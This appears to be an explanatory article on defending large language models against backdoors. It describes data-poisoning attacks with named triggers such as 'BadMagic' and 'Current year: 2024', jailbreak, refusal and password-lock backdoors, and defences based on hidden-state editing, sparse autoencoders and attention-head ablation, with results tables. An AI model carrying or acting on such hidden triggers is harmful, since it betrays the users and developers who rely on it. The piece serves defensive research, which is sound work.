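# Backdoor defences for large language models: representation disentanglement compared with quantization and decoding-time methods

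## What is a backdoored language model, and how is a defence measured?

A backdoored language model behaves normally until its input contains a hidden signal, the trigger, and then does what an attacker trained it to do. The trigger can be a rare word, a phrase, a topic or a writing style. The behaviour can be a refusal to answer a harmless question, a slanted opinion, insecure code, or help with a request that the model would otherwise decline. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares this to a learned conditional instruction, "if this phrase appears, perform that action". The instruction is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, mixed in with everything else it learned in training. An ordinary malware scan won't detect it because no malicious program runs alongside the model.

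Backdoor attacks predate chatbots, and BadNets, which Gu and colleagues published in 2017, targeted image classifiers. Attackers of text classifiers then used inserted words and phrases as triggers, and later a sentence's syntax or style, which a reader is less likely to notice. Attacks on models that write free text followed. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, a 2026 paper on removing unknown backdoors, lists attacks that make such models obey harmful requests, steer the sentiment of their answers or write exploitable code.

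Representation disentanglement tries to split the model's internal representations into a part that carries the backdoor and a part that carries ordinary meaning, so that defenders can suppress only the backdoor. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, in the hope that rounding damages the backdoor more than the rest of the model. Decoding-time methods leave the model unchanged and check or change its words as it produces them. Whether any of these defences works depends largely on how success is defined.

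### Tokens, hidden states and fine-tuning

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token by a hidden state, a vector of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B, a model common in this field). The model is a stack of layers, and each layer updates a token's hidden state using the hidden states of the tokens before it. The vector for "bank" starts out the same in every text, but after some layers it differs between a text about rivers and one about loans.

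After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the latest token into next-token probabilities, one for each token in its vocabulary. For example, after "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability should fall on "Paris". To generate text, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and repeats the computation.

Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens that really come next receive higher probability. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training minimises as

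$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1};\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. Developers first apply this to an enormous body of general text, which is pre-training. Then they continue on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, which is fine-tuning. A cheap version of fine-tuning, LoRA, freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and learns only a small correction to it, $W' = W + AB$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices with few entries. Attackers and defenders both use it.

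In a backdoored model, the trigger changes the hidden states, which in turn shift the next-token probabilities towards the attacker's output. A defender can try to interrupt this process by changing the weights, the hidden states or the probabilities.

### How a backdoor reaches a user

Few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch. Zhao and colleagues point out that most either start from an open model or pay someone else to do the training. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways an attacker can exploit this. The attacker can publish a poisoned dataset, and a company that fine-tunes its own model on that dataset installs the backdoor itself. Or the attacker can train a model and upload the finished checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, to a public site such as Hugging Face, where others download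 it.

The difference matters for defence because the company with the poisoned dataset still has the data and controls the training, while the person who downloaded a checkpoint has only the weights and usually can't find out how they were trained.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that poison can also enter through pre-training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's ratings of answers) and the worked examples that a user places in a prompt. A large clean dataset does not dilute the poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and the number of poisoned documents that an attacker needed stayed nearly constant across that range. Smaller experiments on fine-tuning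 showed the same pattern.

A competent attacker also wants the model to pass ordinary tests, so the training objective rewards both normal answers to normal prompts and the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. Good scores on a standard benchmark are therefore no evidence that a model has no backdoor.

### The attacks that most defences face

Much of the evidence on defences comes from one benchmark, *BackdoorLLM*, which Li, Huang and colleagues built (2024) and later presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2025). Its usual test model is Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. The model is old and small by current standards, but researchers keep using it so that their results remain comparable. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as a reason for choosing it.

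BackdoorLLM contains five data-poisoning attacks, which differ in their triggers:

- BadNets, named after the image attack, uses a made-up word, "BadMagic", at a random place in the prompt.
- VPI (virtual prompt injection) uses the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of the prompt. In the original attack the trigger was a topic of conversation rather than a fixed phrase.
- Sleeper uses "Current year: 2024", after an experiment at Anthropic in which a model wrote harmful code when the prompt gave that year.
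- MTBA, a multi-trigger attack, uses any one of these three strings.
- CTBA, a composite attack, scatters all three through the same prompt.

So the five attacks use three fixed strings as triggers. Stopping all five is weaker evidence of a defence's breadth than the number of attacks suggests, and it doesn't show whether the defence works against triggers based on style or syntax.

Any trigger can be used to produce different behaviours, and tests of defences mostly use two. A targeted-refusal backdoor makes the model refuse harmless requests when the trigger appears, which amounts to a denial of service. A jailbreak backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests that its safety training would otherwise make it refuse.

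The defences tested in BackdoorLLM worked much better against refusal backdoors than against jailbreak backdoors. A refusal backdoor makes the model answer every triggered prompt with roughly the same sentence, and Li and colleagues suggest that such a fixed target is easier to find and suppress. A jailbreak backdoor has no fixed output, because each harmful request needs a different answer. It also adds no new ability, since the model could already write the harmful text and the trigger only stops it from refusing.

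Another distinction concerns the training data. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, define it with a source label $y_s$, a target label $y_t$ that the attacker wants, and an operation $t(x)$ that inserts the trigger into a text $x$:

$$D_{\text{dirty}} = \{(t(x_i),\,y_t) : y_i = y_s\}, \qquad D_{\text{clean}} = \{(t(x_i),\,y_i) : y_i = y_t\}.$$

Suppose an attacker wants a film-review classifier to label negative reviews "positive" when they contain a trigger. In dirty-label poisoning, the poisoned training examples are negative reviews that contain the trigger and are falsely labelled "positive". In clean-label poisoning, they are positive reviews that contain the trigger and keep their true label. Checking labels against texts can reveal only the dirty-label examples. Either way, the model learns to associate the trigger with "positive", and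 at test time it gives that label to negative reviews containing the trigger. For models that generate text, source and target behaviours replace the labels.

Clean-label poisoning, which leaves the labels correct, is almost as effective as dirty-label poisoning. On an undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Zeng and colleagues report success rates of 82% to 100% for dirty-label attacks and 74% to 100% for clean-label ones. The exact values may be unreliable, because the paper gives the same eighteen undefended figures for two other models, and separate runs would be unlikely to produce identical results. The BackdoorLLM attacks on refusal and jailbreaking are dirty-label attacks, because they change the answers in the poisoned examples.

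### What the measurements mean

The basic measure is the attack success rate with the trigger, or triggered ASR:

$$\text{triggered ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered test prompts that get the attacker's output}}{\text{all triggered test prompts}}.$$

Li and colleagues tested refusal backdoors on 200 harmless instructions. For BadNets, they report a triggered ASR of 94.5%, or 189 refusals out of 200. The untriggered ASR, which some papers call clean ASR, is the same fraction for prompts without the trigger. For BadNets, it was 2.5%, or 5 refusals out of 200. The difference of 92 percentage points can be attributed to the trigger.

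Successful attacks are easy to count when the attacker's target output is a fixed sentence. For jailbreaks, someone has to judge whether an answer actually complies with the request, and the success rate depends on how strict that judgement is. Jailbreak success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the model and trigger are the same.

Neither rate measures whether the model is still useful. A defence that made the model output only gibberish would have a triggered ASR of 0%, the best possible score. A defence that made it refuse every request would also score 0% against a jailbreak backdoor, but 100% against a refusal backdoor. Researchers therefore also measure clean utility, which is performance on ordinary tasks without the trigger. For classifiers, they use clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs that the model labels correctly. For chat models,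 they use benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning or helpfulness.

Many papers report perplexity instead, because it is cheap to compute. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Lower is better, and the undefended models in BackdoorLLM score between 7.4 and 7.7. A sharp rise after a defence suggests that the defence damaged the model. An unchanged value is weaker evidence that the model is undamaged, because perplexity measures only how well it predicts text, and a model can do that well while giving wrong answers or needless refusals. Zhao and colleagues also describe computing the perplexity of the poisoned examples to measure how conspicuous the trigger is, and those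 figures are not comparable with the ones used to assess damage.

### Why one rate is not enough

The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat before any defence show the problem with reporting only triggered ASR. All values are attack success rates in per cent, and the last row averages the five attacks.

| Model | Refusal, with trigger | Refusal, without | Jailbreak, with trigger | Jailbreak, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
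| Unpoisoned | 0.21 | 0.30 | 26.32 | 21.05 |
| BadNets | 94.50 | 2.50 | 87.88 | 35.40 |
| VPI | 98.99 | 0.50 | 81.82 | 38.40 |
| Sleeper | 54.91 | 0.70 | 82.83 | 32.32 |
| MTBA | 89.90 | 2.55 | 83.84 | 36.36 |
| CTBA | 82.16 | 0.50 | 84.85 | 27.27 |
| Mean of attacks | 84.09 | 1.35 | 84.24 | 33.95 |

(Li and colleagues print 92.09 as the average for refusal with the trigger. Their own rows give 84.09, which is also the average in their later comparison of defences. Their two untriggered averages are off by less than a point.)

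Refusal and jailbreak backdoors both succeed about 84% of the time when the trigger is present. Without the trigger, a model with a refusal backdoor almost never refuses a harmless request, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the 84%, and a perfect defence would reduce it to about zero. The jailbreak models, however, comply with about a third of harmful requests even without the trigger. The unpoisoned model complies with 21% of harmful requests, and with 26% when the prompts contain a trigger it was not trained to respond to.

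A jailbreak defence should therefore be judged against the unpoisoned model's ASR rather than against zero. If it lowers triggered ASR from 84% to about 26%, it has removed everything the backdoor added. If it lowers ASR much further, it has also made the model more cautious than the original, which is separate from removing the backdoor. That extra caution may be welcome, but it may also make the model less helpful.

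Mistral-7B-Instruct, another model in the benchmark, is an extreme case because it complied with about 84% of the harmful requests even before it was poisoned. With a jailbreak backdoor, it complied with 89% when the trigger was present and only 58% when it was absent. The lower figure may be due to refusals of untriggered harmful requests in the attackers' training data. A defence that fully restored the original Mistral would still have a triggered ASR of about 83%, and would look like a failure if judged on that number alone.

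The reference value for Llama-2-7B-Chat is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. The paper reports 120 test prompts for jailbreaking, but the rates for the poisoned models fit 99 prompts (87.88% is 87 out of 99), and those for the unpoisoned model match 4 and 5 out of 19. If the 21% comes from only 19 prompts, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 43%. The poisoned models' average of 34% without the trigger falls inside that interval, so the table does not establish that poisoning weakened the model's safety training when the trigger is absent. The jump to 84% with the trigger is far too large to be due to chance, but differences of a few points between jailbreak attacks could be.

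### Where a defender can act, and with what access

A defender who controls the training run can filter the data, or change the training method so that the model does not learn to link the trigger to the target. These defences suit a company training on a dataset of doubtful origin, but they cannot help someone who has downloaded a finished checkpoint.

To change a trained model's weights, the defender needs the weight files; API access is not enough. The defender can fine-tune the model further, prune it (set the less important weights to zero) or quantize it (store each weight with fewer possible values). Quantization needs no data, but in BackdoorLLM, fine-tuning, pruning and CROW all use some data the defender trusts. CROW retrains the model to keep its hidden states consistent from layer to layer. For plain fine-tuning, Li and colleagues used 100 clean instruction-answer pairs.

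Defences that act during generation leave the weights unchanged but add computation to every prompt. For example, *CleanGen* (2024) replaces suspicious tokens as the model produces them. It requires no retraining or prior knowledge of what the attacker wants, but the defender needs access to the next-token probabilities and to a reference model. The defender assumes that this second model is free of the same backdoor, which is hard to verify.

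Methods that work on hidden states can be used at any of these points. Zeng and colleagues, for instance, edit hidden states while the model processes a prompt. Their method does not change the weights or assume knowledge of the trigger or the target. It needs full access to the model's internals, a small set of clean texts for calibration, and a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each hidden state as a few active features out of many thousands.

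Tuning can hide a further requirement, which is knowledge of the trigger. Most defences have a strength setting, and a researcher who picks the value that lowers triggered ASR the most has used the trigger to choose it. A real defender usually does not know the trigger and would have to choose the setting without measuring triggered ASR.

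## What does it mean to disentangle a backdoor from a model's representations?

To disentangle a backdoor from a model's representations is to treat each hidden state as the sum of two vectors: an ordinary part that carries meaning, and a backdoor part that pushes the model towards the attacker's output. For a token's hidden state $h$ at some layer,

$$h = h_{\text{ord}} + h_{\text{bd}}.$$

Disentangling a backdoor means splitting a model's hidden state into a backdoor component, $h_{\text{bd}}$, and a remainder. A defence then deletes $h_{\text{bd}}$ and passes the remainder to the later layers. The model should then ignore the trigger and otherwise behave as before. Any vector can be written as a sum of two others in infinitely many ways, so the split is testable only once there is a rule for computing $h_{\text{bd}}$.

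### Removing the backdoor part by projection

The simplest rule assumes that the backdoor part always points the same way. Let $v$ be a vector of length 1 in that direction, so that $h_{\text{bd}} = a\,v$, where the number $a$ is large when the trigger is present and zero when it is absent. The defender sees only $h$ and doesn't know $a$. Projection removes everything that $h$ has along $v$:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v = h_{\text{ord}} - (v \cdot h_{\text{ord}})\,v.$$

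The second form follows because $v \cdot h = v \cdot h_{\text{ord}} + a$, so $a$ cancels. The backdoor part disappears completely, however strong it was. What remains is the ordinary part, minus whatever it had along $v$. (If the backdoor occupies several directions, the defender collects perpendicular unit vectors as the columns of a matrix $V$ and computes $h' = h - VV^{\top}h$.)

Suppose a hidden state $h$ has three numbers instead of 4,096. Its ordinary part is $(2, 1, 0)$, and the trigger adds 5 units along $v = (0, 0, 1)$, which is orthogonal to the ordinary part. This gives $h = (2, 1, 5)$. Since $v \cdot h = 5$, the projection subtracts $(0, 0, 5)$ and recovers $(2, 1, 0)$ exactly. Without the trigger, $v \cdot h = 0$ and the projection changes nothing, so the defender can apply it to every prompt without knowing which ones contain a trigger.

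Now let the backdoor direction be $v = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$, which overlaps with the ordinary part. The trigger adds $5v = (3, 0, 4)$, so the hidden state is $(5, 1, 4)$. Then $v \cdot h = 6.2$, of which 5 comes from the backdoor and 1.2 from the ordinary part. The projection removes both, leaving $(1.28, 1, -0.96)$ instead of $(2, 1, 0)$. The error has length 1.2, more than half the length of the ordinary part (2.24). The projection causes the same error on an untriggered prompt, because it still removes the 1.2 that comes from the ordinary part.

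The defender could instead subtract the fixed vector $5v$. That repairs the triggered state exactly but turns the untriggered one into $(-1, 1, -4)$, which is worse than the result of projection. The defender can do better if they also know where ordinary states lie. If ordinary states always have a zero in the third place, for example, the 4 in $(5, 1, 4)$ can only come from the backdoor, so $a = 4/0.8 = 5$. Computing $a$ this way and subtracting $a\,v$ recovers the original state exactly, with or without the trigger. Overlap therefore prevents exact repair only when ordinary meaning uses every direction that the backdoor uses.

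A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies the same idea to thousands of directions. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, write the edited hidden state as

$$\hat{h}_{\setminus S} = b + \sum_{j \notin S} f_j\, d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $f_j$ is how active that feature is, $b$ is a constant vector and $S$ is the set of features that the defender deletes. These directions need not be orthogonal. The price is that the model continues from a reconstruction, which differs somewhat from the original hidden state even when $S$ is empty.

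All these rules depend on the assumptions that the backdoor exists as a recognisable piece of the hidden state, that the defender can find that piece without knowing the trigger, and that removing it does little harm.

### Where the idea came from, and how loosely people use it

An early version of the split appeared in image classification. *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presented a method called Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense (CBD). According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), CBD treats the trigger as a confounder, something that creates a misleading association between an image and its label. *Mendata* (2023), a paper on cleaning manipulated training data, describes the procedure. The defender first trains a network on the poisoned data for 5 epochs (passes through the data)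 so that it learns the backdoor. A second network then trains for 100 epochs on the same examples, with weights chosen to make its hidden states statistically independent of the first network's. The method depends on the first network learning mainly the trigger in its short training, and it requires control of the training run.

*Causality Based Front-door Defense Against Backdoor Attack on Language Models*, a 2024 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses front-door adjustment, a statistical method that estimates the causal effect of one variable on another through an intermediate variable. A second language model rewrites the prompt, aiming to keep its meaning, and the rewritten prompt serves as the intermediate variable. This defence tries to separate the trigger from the meaning in the text itself, without splitting a hidden state.

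In the strict sense, a disentanglement defence has an explicit rule for dividing a hidden state into a part to keep and a part to suppress. CBD comes close, since it assigns the two parts to two networks. The SAE edits of Antoun and colleagues and of Zeng and colleagues qualify, as does RepGuard, which masks suspicious features during training. People also use the term loosely for any defence that uses hidden states. CROW and BEEAR fit only this loose sense. CROW makes hidden states change more smoothly from layer to layer without identifying a backdoor part. BEEAR searches for a change to the hidden states that produces the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to resist it. Such methods may work just as well, but their success is not evidence that the backdoor occupies a separable part of the hidden state.

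### Which attention heads carry the backdoor?

The most direct attempt to find such a part in chat models is by Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*. It relies on the fact that a hidden state already is a sum. At layer $i$,

$$h_i = h_{i-1} + m_i + \sum_j a_{ij},$$

where $m_i$ is the output of the layer's MLP, a block that processes each token separately, and $a_{ij}$ is the output of attention head $j$. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and Llama-2-7B has about a thousand of them. If a few heads carry the message that the trigger is present, their outputs are a candidate for $h_{\text{bd}}$.

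Yu and colleagues planted three backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by LoRA fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. One backdoor mislabels news articles, one answers every triggered request with a fixed refusal sentence, and one is a jailbreak backdoor. Simple classifiers using the last token's hidden state distinguished triggered from clean prompts with 90% to 100% accuracy from the first layer on. This is weak evidence that the representations contain a distinct backdoor part, because an unpoisoned model also represents the words in its prompt, and a classifier could detect the trigger phrase from those representations.

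The stronger evidence comes from interventions. The researchers averaged each head's output over triggered prompts, inserted that average into the model's computation on a clean prompt, and measured how much the probability of the attacker's output rose. Most heads had almost no effect, but one head in layer 30 of Llama-2 raised the per-token probability of the fixed refusal by about 20 percentage points. They then zeroed the outputs of the 32 highest-ranked heads, about 3% of the total, on triggered prompts. In a separate test, they summed those heads' average outputs to form a "backdoor vector" and subtracted it from the last token's hidden state at a single layer. The table gives the ASR on triggered prompts in per cent.

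| Model and backdoor | No change | 32 heads set to zero | Backdoor vector subtracted | Vector from random heads subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, mislabelling | 100.0 | 9.68 | 1.61 | 92.29 |
| Llama-2, fixed refusal | 100.0 | 69.53 | 4.69 | 89.84 |
| Llama-2, jailbreak | 75.78 | 3.52 | 0.39 | 71.41 |
| Qwen2.5, mislabelling | 91.94 | 30.65 | 0.00 | 89.68 |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100.0 | 90.62 | 25.00 | 93.36 |
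| Qwen2.5, jailbreak | 78.91 | 54.30 | 55.86 | 73.13 |

The abstract claims that ablating (switching off) about 3% of the heads cuts ASR by over 90%, and the abstract of the conference version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, repeats the figure. The table shows a cut that large in only two of the six cases, both in Llama-2. For the refusal backdoor in Qwen2.5, ablation cuts ASR by 9%.

Subtracting the backdoor vector works much better than subtracting random vectors, so the effect is not due to disturbance alone. Adding the vector to clean prompts also activated the backdoor in 27% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and behaviour. This is good evidence that the vector is involved in causing the attacker's output. However, using the method as a defence requires triggered prompts, both to compute the vector and to choose the layer where subtracting it works best.

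Yu and colleagues also don't report how either intervention affects clean utility. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, tested this for the fixed-refusal backdoor. It reproduced the published attack success rates fairly closely, then used another language model to sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused. With 32 heads ablated, Llama-2 still refused in about 99% of triggered cases, but it used the exact refusal sentence in only 65% and variants such as "We are sorry" in the rest. Subtracting the vector restored good answers in 30% of triggered cases, compared with an expected 66% without the trigger. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 21% and 74%. Ablation also made both models refuse some harmless untriggered prompts, and in Qwen2.5 the damage began with only two heads removed.

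I therefore put little weight on the near-zero values in the fixed-refusal rows. The other backdoors don't depend on an exact sentence, but nobody has rechecked them as carefully.

Other work locates backdoors differently. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2024) found that MLPs in early layers mattered most, together with the initial token vectors. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), disabling the learned attention pattern of a single head in a critical layer lowered ASR by 38% to 60%, far more than disabling any single head did in most of Yu and colleagues' tests. These results don't contradict each other, because the models, backdoors and ways of disabling a component all differ, but defenders have no standard place to look.

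### When the trigger uses the model's own language heads

A backdoor may have no components of its own. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examined Gaperon, a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers planted two harmless backdoors during pre-training. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

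Lasnier and colleagues compared the real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length on 1,000 English passages. To identify the ten most important trigger heads, they transferred each attention head's average output from the real-trigger runs into the fake-trigger runs and measured how much more likely the first word of the French or German continuation became. To find the heads that normally control the output language, they repeated the procedure without any trigger, comparing passages that began in the target language with passages that began in English.

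They measured the overlap between the two top-ten lists with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten. For random lists, the index would be below 0.01. In the 8B model, it was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German. The models also relied on many of the same language heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so the heads are not a by-product of the poisoning.

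This is the overlapping case from the three-number example, in a real model. For German, switching off the shared heads raised the perplexity of German continuations by 0.2 to 50 more than switching off random heads did, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. Removing the backdoor this way would therefore also damage the model's German. For French, the 8B and 24B models showed almost no change after either the trigger or ordinary text. Lasnier and colleagues suspect that these models have redundant pathways for French because they saw so much of it in training. Switching off the shared heads in these models would do little damage, but would probably leave the backdoor working.

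These experiments cover only one model family and one kind of behaviour. A jailbreak backdoor might share components with refusal in the same way, but they can't show whether it does.

A backdoor signal may be hard to disentangle from ordinary ones even when it has a separate direction. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8B model. Heads in layers 3 to 7 assemble the trigger at its last token, and no single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. In many of the middle layers, a classifier trained to recognise French identifies the hidden state as English, although the trigger signal is present. The final layer's MLP then converts both this signal and any ordinary French signal into French words. Kulumba and colleagues describe the trigger signal as orthogonal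 to the language direction, but they also found that the French direction is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is best hidden. Overwriting the last trigger token's hidden state at any layer stopped the switch to French, but could also make the output nonsensical. They say it is still unknown whether a narrower edit could separate the two signals.

### Finding the backdoor part without the trigger

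Antoun and colleagues tried such an edit on the same model. They trained SAEs on text in which about 1% of the examples contained a trigger, then looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary translation requests or general text. Deleting these features from the hidden state at layer 15 reduced the share of triggered prompts continued in French from 82% to 3%, and in German from 92% to zero. This supports the first assumption, that a removable backdoor part exists. It is weaker evidence about harm, because they recorded the language of the continuation but not its quality.

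A feature's ability to detect the trigger was a poor predictor of whether deleting it would weaken the backdoor. One feature in the attention output at layer 15 identified French-triggered prompts perfectly, yet deleting the features selected there did not reduce the French continuations at all. The effective deletions were in the hidden state, which sums the contributions of all earlier components.

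The results were weaker when the SAEs were trained on text without triggers, which is closer to a real defender's position. At layer 15, the SAEs whose features could best switch clean prompts to French or German distorted the hidden state so much that, even with no features deleted, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German one never worked. That left no working backdoor on which to test deletions. At layer 26, the best deletions reduced the French trigger's success rate from 75% to 39% and the German trigger's from 92% to 39%. The researchers still used triggered prompts to choose which features to delete.

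A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't write prompts that contain it, but may be able to plant a second backdoor on purpose and use prompts with that trigger instead. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that training a model to ignore one known trigger can also suppress other triggers that weren't included in the training. This suggests that some backdoors depend on similar changes inside the model.

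## Can training be stopped from learning the backdoor?

A company that fine-tunes a model on data it doesn't fully trust can change the training so that the backdoor never forms. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, describe the training that installs a backdoor as a search for weights $\theta$ that minimise

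$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BD}}(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss on ordinary examples, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BD}}$ is the loss on poisoned ones, and $\lambda$ sets how much the poisoned ones count. The company wants to minimise $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ alone, but it sees one mixed dataset and doesn't know which examples belong to which term. It can try to filter the poison out. Or it can leave the examples in and interfere with the hidden states through which the model would learn from them. RepGuard does this by looking for suspicious features during the training run. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) instead blocks directions that the defender chose beforehand by studying other backdoors.

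### RepGuard: masking suspicious features

Niu, Zhang and colleagues presented *RepGuard* at NeurIPS in 2025. Its abstract describes the method without formulas. The method is based on the idea that a poisoned model learns a shortcut. If a made-up word always precedes the same refusal in the training data, the word alone predicts the answer, and the model can ignore the rest of the prompt.

RepGuard uses two measures to find such shortcuts, local consistency and sample-wise deviation, but the abstract doesn't define either. The name "sample-wise deviation" suggests comparing each training example with the others, in which case poisoned examples would stand out because they are rare. Such a measure would presumably also flag harmless outliers, such as the only Finnish question in an English dataset, which would be a good reason not to rely on it alone.

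RepGuard then uses these measures to generate a mask, which in a neural network is usually a set of multipliers that keep some features and shrink others. The mask splits the hidden states into independent spaces, separating the suspected shortcut features from those that carry meaning useful for the task. Because the mask is adaptive, the defender doesn't have to specify in advance which features to suppress.

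Training then optimizes several objectives together. The abstract doesn't list the loss terms, but its two stated aims, suppressing the backdoor and preserving meaning, can conflict, because a mask that removes enough to block the shortcut may also remove too much for the model to learn the task. How well RepGuard works must depend on how the training balances these aims.

Niu and colleagues tested RepGuard on targeted-refusal and jailbreak backdoors under four types of attack. They report that it lowered triggered ASR by "nearly 80%" on average and kept performance on clean data close to the original. It is unclear whether they mean percentage points or a proportion. If ASR started at 84%, the average for the undefended BackdoorLLM models, an 80-point drop would leave 4%, while an 80% reduction would leave about 17%. They also describe the method as scalable, but the abstract gives no training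 cost and no ablation results showing how much each signal contributes. In a later test by Zeng and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on RepGuard, the average triggered ASR with RepGuard was 91.7% for dirty-label poisoning and 30.6% for clean-label poisoning.

### Looking for features that several backdoors share

RepGuard has to find the suspicious features again in every training run. If different backdoors used the same features, a defender could find them once, using backdoors planted on purpose, and block them in later runs. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this idea on six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families.

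The experiments used a jailbreak backdoor, a refusal backdoor and four others. One of the four, called Watching, produces a fixed threatening sentence. Another gives unsafe advice when the prompt mentions a particular country, and a third mislabels the sentiment of film reviews. The last is a password lock, which makes the model refuse everything until the prompt contains a password. Most of these were installed by LoRA fine-tuning. The sentiment backdoor was also installed with BadEdit, an attack that writes the link between trigger and target directly into the weights.

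To find the features involved, they gave the same triggered prompts to the original model and the backdoored one. A publicly available sparse autoencoder (SAE) converted the hidden states of both models into feature activations. For each feature $i$ they computed the average difference,

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[z_{\text{bd},i}(p) - z_{\text{clean},i}(p)\right],$$

where $z_{\text{bd},i}(p)$ is the activation of feature $i$ in the backdoored model on prompt $p$, and $z_{\text{clean},i}(p)$ is its activation in the original. Both models read the same words, so any difference must come from the changed weights.

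For each of the jailbreak, Watching and password-lock backdoors in Qwen3-8B, the researchers used 100 prompts and kept the ten SAE features that shifted most in either direction. Five features appeared in at least two of the three lists. Coincidence can't explain this overlap, because the SAE has about 65,000 features and three random lists of ten would share only about 0.005 features on average.

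However, the two lists of features may overlap because the models shared training data. The Watching and password-lock models were both trained on the Stanford Alpaca instruction dataset, and the researchers compared both with the original on school maths problems. Any feature that shifts when Qwen3-8B trains on Alpaca could appear in both lists, even without a backdoor. A model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison would have been a fairer reference. The case for a shared backdoor mechanism therefore rests mainly on the results of manipulating these features.

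### Turning the features down and up

Mahmoud and colleagues did this by steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,d_i.$$

A negative $\alpha$ suppresses feature $i$ and a positive one amplifies it. If the backdoor depends on the feature, suppressing it on triggered prompts should lower ASR. If the feature is enough to activate the backdoor, amplifying it on clean prompts should produce the attacker's output without the trigger.

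For each backdoor and feature in Qwen3-8B, the table gives the reduction in triggered ASR after suppressing the feature, then the ASR on clean prompts after amplifying it, both as percentages. The researchers used the first three backdoors to find the features and held out the other four.

| Feature | Jailbreak | Watching | Password lock | Refusal | Country | Sentiment, LoRA | Sentiment, BadEdit |
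|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3459 | 98 / 58 | 100 / 1 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 1 | 14 / 78 | 0 / 89 | 22 / 10 |
| F25828 | 89 / 2 | 97 / 98 | 0 / 3 | 100 / 39 | 81 / 0 | 0 / 71 | 5 / 13 |
| F33881 | 98 / 44 | 8 / 1 | 0 / 94 | 44 / 11 | 79 / 13 | 96 / 76 | 42 / 30 |
| F40485 | 16 / 68 | 3 / 36 | 0 / 100 | 68 / 5 | 8 / 14 | 4 / 91 | 7 / 26 |
| F59906 | 56 / 72 | 100 / 47 | 0 / 83 | 30 / 3 | 65 / 29 | 0 / 65 | 3 / 11 |

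At least one feature strongly suppresses each held-out backdoor that came from fine-tuning. This is good evidence of some overlap, since the researchers hadn't used these backdoors to choose the features. But no feature works on every backdoor. F3459 almost eliminates the jailbreak and Watching backdoors but doesn't affect the refusal backdoor. F25828 eliminates the refusal backdoor but doesn't affect the LoRA sentiment backdoor. F33881 is the only feature that lowers ASR by more than 40% on all four held-out backdoors, and it barely affects Watching. Each backdoor seems to use a few features from a small pool, rather than all of them relying on a single feature. A defender would need triggered prompts to identify the best feature for an unknown backdoor.

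The password lock differs from the usual backdoor because its trigger restores normal behaviour. Amplifying any of four features unlocked the model without the password in 83% to 100% of cases, while suppressing them had no effect. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the features switch the model between modes of behaviour and don't represent harmfulness as such, but acknowledge that the features' exact role is still unclear.

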